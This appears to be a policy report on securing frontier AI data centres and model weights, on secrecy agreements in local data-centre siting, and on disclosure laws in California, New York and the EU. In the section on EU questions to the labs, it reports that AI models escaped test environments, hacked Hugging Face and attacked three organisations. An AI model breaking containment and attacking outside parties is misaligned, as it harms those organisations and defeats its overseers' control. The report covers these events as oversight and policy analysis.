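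Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less when Nevo compared the companies' published plans in 2025. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had made no commitment to specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These promises were minimums, so a company may be better protected than it promised, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

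They would not learn much from ordinary security certificates either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. Companies are at least helping work out what SL5 involves. The draft standard's acknowledgements list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not mean they endorse it. Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to her profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme.

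### What has to stay secret

The SL5 draft is public, so the intelligence services it is meant to defend against can read it. The Task Force published it to get criticism and to give chipmakers, builders and AI companies time to prepare. NIST, the US government's standards agency, also released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as a public draft in July, and warned commenters that it might have to release their comments under freedom of information law. The NIST draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

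Publishing a standard is different from publishing how one building meets it. Security engineers generally want a system to stay safe even if an attacker knows its design, and most of the measures in the draft can meet that test if the operator keeps certain details private.

| Measure | What an operator could publish | What it has good reason to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | That no outside connection exists | Cable routes and unrepaired faults |
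| Bandwidth limit | The rule, and how long a full copy would take | What sets off an alarm |
| Secure rooms and shielding | The building standard | Floor plans and test results showing weak spots |
| Guards and two-person rules | The rules | Names, shifts and response plans |
| Staff vetting | The levels and criteria | Personal files and leads about foreign spies |
| Supply-chain checks | The types of test | Delivery routes and the suppliers of critical parts |
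| Encryption | The method | The keys |

A few measures depend more heavily on secrecy. For example, RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, where any attempt to open it would alert the security team. The copy would be useless against a thief who knew it was fake, so RAND would keep such traps secret from most employees. Many experts doubt that these traps work at all.

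The table omits water use, peak power, ownership and tax relief because none of the security measures depends on hiding them. Power is the closest to an exception, since the draft includes protections against spies who infer a machine's activity from tiny changes in its electricity supply. But a site's annual or peak total is far too coarse to reveal that activity. To justify keeping such totals secret, supporters of this view must also argue that harmless facts become dangerous in combination.

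RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share everything about their defences, but says policymakers need to be able to discuss those defences with them. Otherwise, one security team's odd view of the risks could affect people far outside the company.

### Slower research and higher costs

Under SL5, researchers would have to get code tested and signed before running it on a protected model. They could not use many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work, because those tools need full access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a compromise that allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights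 with limits on the output, 50 to work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

Supporters reply that well-designed tools could remove much of the conflict. A researcher who can query a model through a restricted program may not need the weights. The SL5 draft also allows more freedom on the wider air-gapped network, where AI systems could write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of each one. This should help routine experiments more than research that must examine the weights directly, such as work on why a model behaves as it does.

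Nevo's main answer is that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now but need not use them all immediately. Research could continue at full speed until a model became important enough to protect. This delays the slowdown, but much of the money must be spent in advance because a shielded building can't be built, or a chip redesigned, in six months. A government would also have to recognise when to apply the strictest protections, since applying them after a rival had copied the weights would protect only later models.

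Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. The largest ordinary AI data centres already cost that much, so the estimate does not show how much of the money would go to security.

Protecting research ideas would be harder still. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, says that isolated sites, intensive vetting and limits on travel, communication and remote work might all be necessary against the most capable states. The paper leaves companies to decide which ideas warrant these measures. A lab that chose to protect most of its ideas would have to impose them on far more people than the few who handle weights.

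### Vetting a foreign workforce

Strict vetting is especially awkward for US labs because many of their researchers come from abroad. In July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72% now work at US institutions. If vetting made these researchers feel unwelcome, some might move to a rival country, which would gain their skills without having to steal them.

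A rule based on nationality proved disruptive in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

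Just Security argues for vetting people according to what they can access and whom they deal with. Most employees would need only basic checks. Those who test whether unreleased models can help with weapons or hacking would face questions about their travel, money and foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny. US defence and semiconductor companies have vetted staff in a similar way for decades, and the five levels in the SL5 draft follow the same logic.

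AI companies can do only part of the vetting of job candidates themselves. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell candidates what is being investigated and let them request a copy. A specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company would not want to show a suspected spy its evidence. The government could hold the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, though the candidate would then find it harder to challenge a mistake. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting among the support that agencies may offer.

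The SL5 Task Force calls private vetting inherently limited and is unsure whether any company could do it well enough without government help. It also has not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

### Fewer outsiders inside

A site built to the SL5 draft could still admit an inspector, but only if someone with the highest clearance escorted them at all times. Supporters reply that strict security involves more testing by outsiders. RAND's measures for SL3 already include test attacks by an elite outside team that has an employee's login and full knowledge of the system's design and code. Nevo would add attacks every three months, led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better ways of auditing AI companies' security seventh among its most important priorities.

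These testers would look for ways to steal or sabotage a model. They would not check a site's electricity use for a utility commission, but a meter outside the secure rooms could do that without risk to the weights. Questions about the models are harder to answer from outside. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for outside review of the company's risk reports and for redactions in the published versions.

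The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decide whether a room meets the standard. The Task Force lists as an open question whether self-certification gives as much assurance as government accreditation. Until it has an answer, a company could keep outsiders away by citing a standard that nobody else has confirmed it meets.

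## The case for a public right to know

Residents near a planned data centre ask who is building it, how much water and power it will use and what tax relief it will get, but they seldom ask to see its secure rooms. They want answers before their officials approve the project. Supporters of a public right to know think the people who supply a project's land, water, electricity and subsidies are entitled to those answers.

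### Consent without information

A council that votes for a data centre commits its residents to giving up water, grid capacity or tax revenue, usually in return for jobs and later taxes. Supporters of a public right to know argue that residents who could not find out the terms never agreed to them, so the vote does not show whether the town consents. Shannon McManus, who lives near a site in Louisiana, said in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*: "The information should have been available before decisions were made, not after."

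An official bound by a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) cannot ask voters what they think of such a bargain, and voters cannot judge a decision they have not heard about. This weakens the objection that voters elect councils to make these decisions for them and don't expect a referendum on every factory. Sometimes the elected officials don't know either. In one New Mexico county, staff negotiated over a $165 billion data centre under an NDA that kept elected officials uninformed, according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* (2026).

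In *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, urges local governments to refuse these agreements. In *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*, it calls on Congress to prohibit them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made a similar appeal to the states in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026).

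Legislators from both main US parties have called for more openness about data centres. In Minnesota, the Democrat Emma Greenman sponsored a bipartisan bill after local officials said their nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) stopped them from commenting on proposed data centres, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*. Drew Roach, a Minnesota Republican, called for "100% transparency with the public", the Minnesota House of Representatives reported. Clint Moses, a Republican who introduced a bill to ban data-centre NDAs in Wisconsin, accepts that economic development generally needs some confidentiality, but makes an exception for data centres because they affect so many people.

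### How a company sites a data centre in secret

A developer typically approaches a town's economic development office while still comparing sites, and asks officials to sign an NDA before it shares its plans. It may negotiate through a shell company or give the project a code name. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, the NDAs for a $3.6 billion campus used the names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Officials then work on zoning, utilities and tax incentives under the NDA, and a council may hold some of the important votes before the project is announced.

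Meta's $1 billion data centre in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, followed this pattern. Wisconsin Watch reconstructed the sequence.

| Date | Step | What residents could find out |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The city's development corporation signs an NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC | Nothing, since the NDA covers even the project's existence |
| July 2024 | The council votes 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with another shell company, Degas LLC | Neither the agenda nor the minutes mention a data centre |
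| November 2024 | The council creates a special tax district to help fund the development | The agreement mentions a data centre, but the agenda and minutes do not |
| February 2025 | The corporation announces a "potential data center project" | What the project is, but not whose |
| April 2025 | A news report identifies Meta as the likely company | The probable owner |
| December 2025 | Meta confirms its involvement | The owner |

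The council voted twice before anyone announced that a data centre might be coming. When Meta wrote on Facebook that it was honoured to have joined the community, a resident replied, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

Trent Campbell, who heads the development corporation, says the city was as transparent as it could be. Officials had identified the site for a major development as early as 2019, and for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the project would go ahead. That is a fair explanation for saying nothing in the first few months, but a weaker one for leaving the data centre off the agenda when the council was voting on public funding for it.

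Balloonist also signed an NDA with Menomonie, another Wisconsin city, in February 2024. Two months later the council unanimously changed a land-use rule so that "warehousing" included data centres. Residents heard about the $1.6 billion proposal only in July 2025. The mayor put it on hold that September, and in January 2026 the council reversed the rule change, citing community feedback. Telling residents seems to have changed the decision.

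These agreements are common. In Virginia, Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, according to the AI Now Institute. Some news reports describe the 31 as projects or officials instead of localities, but in each version about four in five had an NDA. In Louisiana, reporters used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024 for data centres and other projects.

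Officials can also keep a project quiet without signing an NDA. In DeForest, a suburb of Madison, village staff were discussing strategy with the developer QTS and a utility in March 2025, seven months before the public announcement. Wisconsin Watch describes this as secrecy without an NDA, so a ban on NDAs would not have led anyone in DeForest to disclose the project sooner.

### What they want published

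A bill introduced in Kentucky in early 2026, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data centers* (2026), is unusually exact about the facts that residents should get:

- Ownership and location: the name of the owner or operator, and where the project is.
- Power: projected and actual electricity demand, including the peak.
- Water: projected and actual withdrawals, consumption and wastewater.
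- Public money: the amount and type of every subsidy or tax benefit, public spending on infrastructure for the site, and any terms for taking benefits back if the company breaks its promises.
- New infrastructure: the power plants, power lines, water mains and sewers that the site needs.
- Environmental promises: what the company has agreed to do to limit damage or save resources.

The bill would also stop agencies from treating pollution totals as confidential merely because they concern a data centre. Noise is not on the list, although residents commonly worry about it and about the fuel that backup generators burn (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*).

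Nothing on the list describes guards, access rules, computer networks or floor plans. The bill expressly exempts trade secrets, proprietary technical specifications, cybersecurity systems and internal operational designs from its disclosure requirements. It also does not require disclosure of which models run at a site or for which customers. Location is the item most obviously useful to an attacker, but an attacker can usually find a large site in satellite images anyway.

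Residents might still learn less than the list suggests. The bill would give them the name of the owner or operator, who may only be the landlord of the AI company using the building. The exception for trade secrets is another gap, since operators have already claimed in US court filings that basic water figures are trade secrets.

Timing is a bigger problem for informed consent. Under the bill, an agency would publish the facts when it signed a development agreement, issued a permit or gave final approval, so residents could still find out too late to influence the decision. To help prevent this, the bill would void contract terms that override the state's open-records and open-meetings laws. It would also allow officials, but not require them, to discuss a project's effects on utilities and the environment earlier, regardless of what they had signed.

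Only some bills on data centers' water use call for peak as well as annual figures. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists 17 bills, eight of which mention peak or maximum use. One of the California bills would require an operator to tell its water supplier, under penalty of perjury, how much water it expects to use on the busiest day, in the busiest month and in an average year.

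Another Californian bill would require detailed monthly figures on power, water and generator fuel, but allow only anonymised totals to be published. Those totals would help the state plan its grid, but residents could not learn from them how much a nearby data centre uses.

### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have good commercial reasons for keeping a project quiet in its first months. The simplest is that landowners will ask for more if they know the land is for a data centre, because data-centre developers often pay far more than other buyers. Neila Wilson, a data-centre director at Visa, told an industry conference that the price then "goes up exponentially", according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. A company that needs land from several owners has even more to lose, because the last one to sell could hold up the whole project.

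Companies also want to hide their plans from competitors. Tricia Braun, who leads the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, says a company in any industry would rather not reveal where it is going or how fast. A rival that knew a site's planned power supply before construction began could estimate how much computing capacity the company was about to add. Google says NDAs protect its building designs, new technologies and infrastructure strategy. Towns compete too, and an NDA keeps neighbouring towns from learning which properties a developer is considering.

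Securities law gives publicly traded companies another reason to use NDAs. News of a large new site could move a company's share price, so an official who traded on it before the announcement might break insider-trading rules without realising. Wes Cummins is chief executive of Applied Digital, which is building the Rapides Parish campus. In an interview with the US public broadcaster NPR, republished by Michigan Public, he said this was the main reason his company used NDAs, but that he would love to stop because "it just feels sneaky to people".

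Early plans are also unreliable. A developer may study several sites and build on only one, and it may not yet know who will rent the building or how to finance it. Publishing a rough estimate of water use could start a fight over a project that never gets built. Braun would tell the public about a proposal once staff had checked that it was workable and it was ready for elected officials to consider. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, adds that nearly every new data centre then goes through a public process that brings out the relevant facts.

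Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that NDAs can leave the government better informed, because companies share more with officials who have promised confidentiality and more officials can join the discussions. Without the agreements, she says, companies would not negotiate and the agency's work "just doesn't happen".

These are better reasons for a delay than for secrecy up to the final vote. The argument about land prices no longer applies once the company has bought the land, and some of the company's savings come at the expense of local landowners. A public announcement would solve the insider-trading problem, because the information would no longer be private. If Beaver Dam had followed Braun's rule, residents would arguably have heard about the data centre before the council's vote in July 2024, at least seven months earlier than they did.

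West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, did not use NDAs for the $10 billion data centre a company is building there. The parish has posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and final contract on its website. Kenny Havard, the parish president, would consider an NDA only for proprietary information. Residents can read the terms, though they still worry about water, noise and tax relief.

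One such deal does not prove that every company would accept the same openness, especially if another parish offers secrecy. David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, says that controlling information gives developers an advantage as they look for the best deal among counties. A statewide rule would at least stop counties from competing to offer secrecy.

None of the officials and executives defending NDAs in the reporting by Wisconsin Watch, Michigan Public, Bisnow and Saxena mentions theft, sabotage or espionage. The closest reference to security is Bisnow's description of an industry culture of "security through obscurity", which firms often saw as a competitive and operational advantage. Companies may have security concerns that they do not discuss with reporters, but these NDAs begin well before there is a building to attack or a model to steal.

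### State bills and local rules

Legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against data-centre NDAs, but business groups have opposed them and most have failed or stalled. Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that only Delaware's had cleared a legislature by late August 2026. Delaware's bill passed the state Senate 20–0 and the House 37–3 in June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026).

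The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that prevent the public from getting information about data centres that can use 100 megawatts or more. In July the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026).

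The same memorandum lists nine states where similar bills had stalled by July, including Georgia, Illinois, Minnesota and Wisconsin. New Jersey was also on the list, but its Senate passed a ban in October (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*, 2026). A Pennsylvania Senate committee also approved a ban that autumn (*Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*, 2026). Governor Josh Shapiro had already banned the agreements for state agencies under his control. Bills in Michigan and Ohio, still active in July, would fine officials up to $1,000 for signing one.

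Some opponents object to how widely a ban on NDAs would apply. A North Dakota bill covered all industrial projects as well as data centres. The governor warned that under it the state-owned Bank of North Dakota could promise confidentiality to a farm applying for a loan, but not to an ethanol plant, according to News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (2026). A proposed amendment would let agencies sign NDAs for information that state law already keeps confidential.

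Other states have passed more limited disclosure rules. Florida's new data-centre law does not ban NDAs (Florida Phoenix, *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*, 2026), but it makes development agreements public after 12 months, by which time construction may be under way. In September, California's governor signed seven data-centre laws that include a duty to disclose water use (Maxwell, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*, 2026).

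Oklahoma's legislature passed a rule requiring electricity customers with a peak demand of at least 75 megawatts to notify the state utility regulator, the county commissioners and the owners of adjacent property within 60 days of buying land. Because the notice comes after the purchase, developers can still buy land without disclosure raising the price, and neighbours don't have to wait for a public announcement to learn of the sale.

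Pima County, Arizona, has a rule that fits the argument about consent especially well. According to the AI Now Institute, all NDAs expire 90 days before a county body votes on a project, and the details must then become public. Developers can keep details private early on, but they cannot use an NDA to hide expected power and water use until after the vote. Big Rapids Township in Michigan goes further and forbids its employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

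### Companies that have given up NDAs

In March 2026, Microsoft became the first large technology company to announce that it would stop using NDAs with local governments where it builds data centres. It had signed one with Kenosha, Wisconsin, less than two years earlier. The company said it wanted to strengthen public trust, which had become a practical concern because local opposition was blocking projects. At an Ohio hearing some weeks later, representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise, Bisnow reported.

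Amazon changed its position on NDAs in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned their use. OpenAI followed in November but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. If companies this large can do without NDAs, others will find it harder to argue that data centres can't go ahead without them.

Openness may also help developers. David Tolson, chief executive of DBT Data, says his company won over a community that had rejected five earlier projects by promising to share detailed plans before filing them. This is Tolson's own account, but it is consistent with the anger that nondisclosure agreements have caused elsewhere.

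The large companies' promises cover their own agreements with public officials and do not always bind their partners or contractors. Saxena reports, for example, that OpenAI's partners on a Wisconsin project signed two confidentiality agreements with a state economic development agency, and that both are still in force. Many developers have also signed NDAs with their future tenants, which can prevent them from naming the company that will use a data centre even after they have announced the project.

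## The case for disclosure to vetted overseers

Unlike a data centre's water use, the results of a test of its guards can't be published safely, because they could help a thief. Someone outside the company still has reason to see them, since a company that checks only itself can hide a failure. Supporters of controlled disclosure would show the results to a vetted overseer who must keep the details confidential. The public would see the rules, the overseer's verdict on whether the company follows them, and an account of serious incidents.

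Disclosure to vetted overseers only works if the overseer can get the details, has the skill to judge them and can punish a company that lies. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but most such measures were voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have turned some of these practices into law, but their laws differ considerably on who should read what.

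### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers (annual revenue above $500 million), which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

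The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a plan well short of SL3 and comply by following it. The law does not separately require details about guards or buildings, and the landlord of a shared data centre has no duties unless it also develops frontier models.

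The law lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. But they don't have to send the full text to anyone. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but no official has a duty to compare it with the published version.

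State officials receive some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Only staff who need the information may read it. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised incident totals each year.

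The definition of an incident leaves a large gap, because theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a frontier model and quietly used it for spying, the developer would generally have no duty to tell California. The 2023 breach of OpenAI would not have counted either, because nobody was killed or injured.

A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is less than an hour's sales. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and only the attorney general can sue. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

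A developer that found a way to train a highly capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law. To guard against this, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's text closely, including the rule on redactions and the narrow definition of a reportable theft. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced.

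Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they decide that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by a levy on large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which would help the state find out who controls a frontier model.

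The new office can write further rules, and the act mentions sending frameworks to the office as one option. If the office required the unredacted text, New York would close the main gap in California's law. But the final act omits the independent audits and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Without them, officials would have few ways to find out that a company's account was wrong.

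### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

Signatories to the code set a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same range. For unreleased weights, the code lists measures such as encryption, an inventory of the devices that store them, and limits on who can enter data centres.

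Signatories send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. Deaths and injuries fall under a separate category.

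A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in sales could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full security plan | Nobody, but the company must keep it for five years | Nobody, unless the new office makes a rule | The AI Office, from companies that signed the code |
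| What the public sees | The framework with explained redactions, and yearly incident totals | The same, with incident totals from 2028 | A summary in some cases |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition | Five days under the code |
| Maximum penalty for lying | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million |

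None of these three laws requires a regulator to publish a verdict on a company's security, though that is the part of controlled disclosure that would best make up for the details the public doesn't see. The public gets the company's own description, with or without redactions, and perhaps a count of incidents.

### The EU's questions to the labs

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative.

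Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to be sure that labs had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission mainly asked labs how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what the labs do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It did not name the companies it had written to.

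Two incidents that summer prompted further questions from the Commission. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

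Both labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office wanted to know how the labs contain and test their models. The Commission asked, among other security questions, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

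In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far the Commission has told the public what it asked about, while the replies remain with officials.

The insufficient documents are good evidence that an overseer needs the power to demand answers. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying. The Commission can also evaluate models and tell companies to take specific measures.

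It is less clear whether the Commission can punish what it finds. The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have little authority over a lab's newest models while they are still in testing and their weights are unreleased.

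The duty to report incidents is uncertain too. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the law required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law did require it but may not cover future incidents.

In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, involving "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. Until that is settled, a company can leave a borderline incident unreported without clearly breaking the law.

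### Protection for whistleblowers

If a company hides a failed security test from its regulator, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or company policies to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law, and from punishing them for doing so. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

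Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except those in which they are accused. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that reporting was probably one reason for it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that relief.

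The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Older California law protects other employees who report violations. The final changes to the bill removed contractors from the new protection, which is a serious gap for physical security because contractors often maintain servers and would notice a broken access rule before a risk analyst did. The new protection also does not cover telling a journalist or a town council, so even a whistleblower's information reaches only a limited group.

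The EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These give it sources of information that the labs do not control. Whistleblowing is still a poor substitute for inspections, since it depends on someone noticing a problem and risking their career to report it.

### Independent audits of security

An auditor can look for problems without waiting for anyone to complain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies. AVERI works out how these audits should be done but does not sell them.

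*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes an audit as a check by outsiders of a company's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on the result. At the lowest level, auditors examine one system for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. These levels rate the audit itself, unlike RAND's Security Levels, which rate the company's defences. Because a company could pass a quick audit against a demanding security standard, the public would need to know both the assurance level and the standard to judge how much a pass shows.

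Such an audit could replace the self-certification that the SL5 draft allows. An outside auditor could compare a secure room with its floor plans, test the alarms and interview the guards, then publish only which standard they used, how thoroughly they checked and whether the site passed.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law only requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and a company that used none can comply by saying so.

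Outside reviewers have already worked with confidential company material. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, which it judged very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had read the unredacted version. In its own published review, METR agreed with the overall assessment but had reservations about some of the arguments and evidence. Readers could not see the redacted parts, but they learned that an independent group had read them and accepted the conclusion.

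The case shows that a company can let a critic read its secrets and publish a partly critical opinion. But Anthropic could have declined the review, which covered how models behave. Reviewers of data-centre security would need to know about locks, networks and guards, and would have to visit the site.

### Government inspection of data centres

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how government oversight could progress from reports to inspections. Companies would first report on their security and their large data centres. Auditors would then receive detailed, anonymised reports on how the largest sites use their chips. Later, inspectors could visit to check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the usage reports.

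One proposal would let an auditor check for hidden training runs without seeing anyone's data. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, which must answer within a set time. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, or with work that the company has declared. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use, so a late answer is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a hidden run.

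Under the paper's proposal, companies could get the newest chips only if they accepted this oversight. This would give them a stronger reason to cooperate than a $1 million penalty, because a lab without chips cannot train its next model. It would also give the regulator great power over private businesses, so companies would need a way to appeal.

These remain proposals. Euractiv describes EU powers covering information, model evaluations and corrective measures, but does not mention visits to data centres. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not provide for such visits. At present, a regulator who wanted to check a data centre's physical security would mostly have to ask the company.

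### One failed test, from operator to public

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to have outsiders test its physical security every year and to fix any serious fault within 30 days. The testers reach a room containing model weights without the required escort. They cannot copy anything, but a real intruder would have been close to the weights.

A system of controlled disclosure could divide the information like this:

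| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's security team | The route, the equipment that failed and the staff involved | The same day |
| The regulator | The site, the rule that failed, how far the testers got, any sign of earlier intruders, and the repair plan | Within three days |
| A legislative committee | Serious failures at each company, and any overdue repairs | Every three months |
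| The public | One serious failure of access control that year, repaired in 24 days and confirmed by a second test | After the repair |

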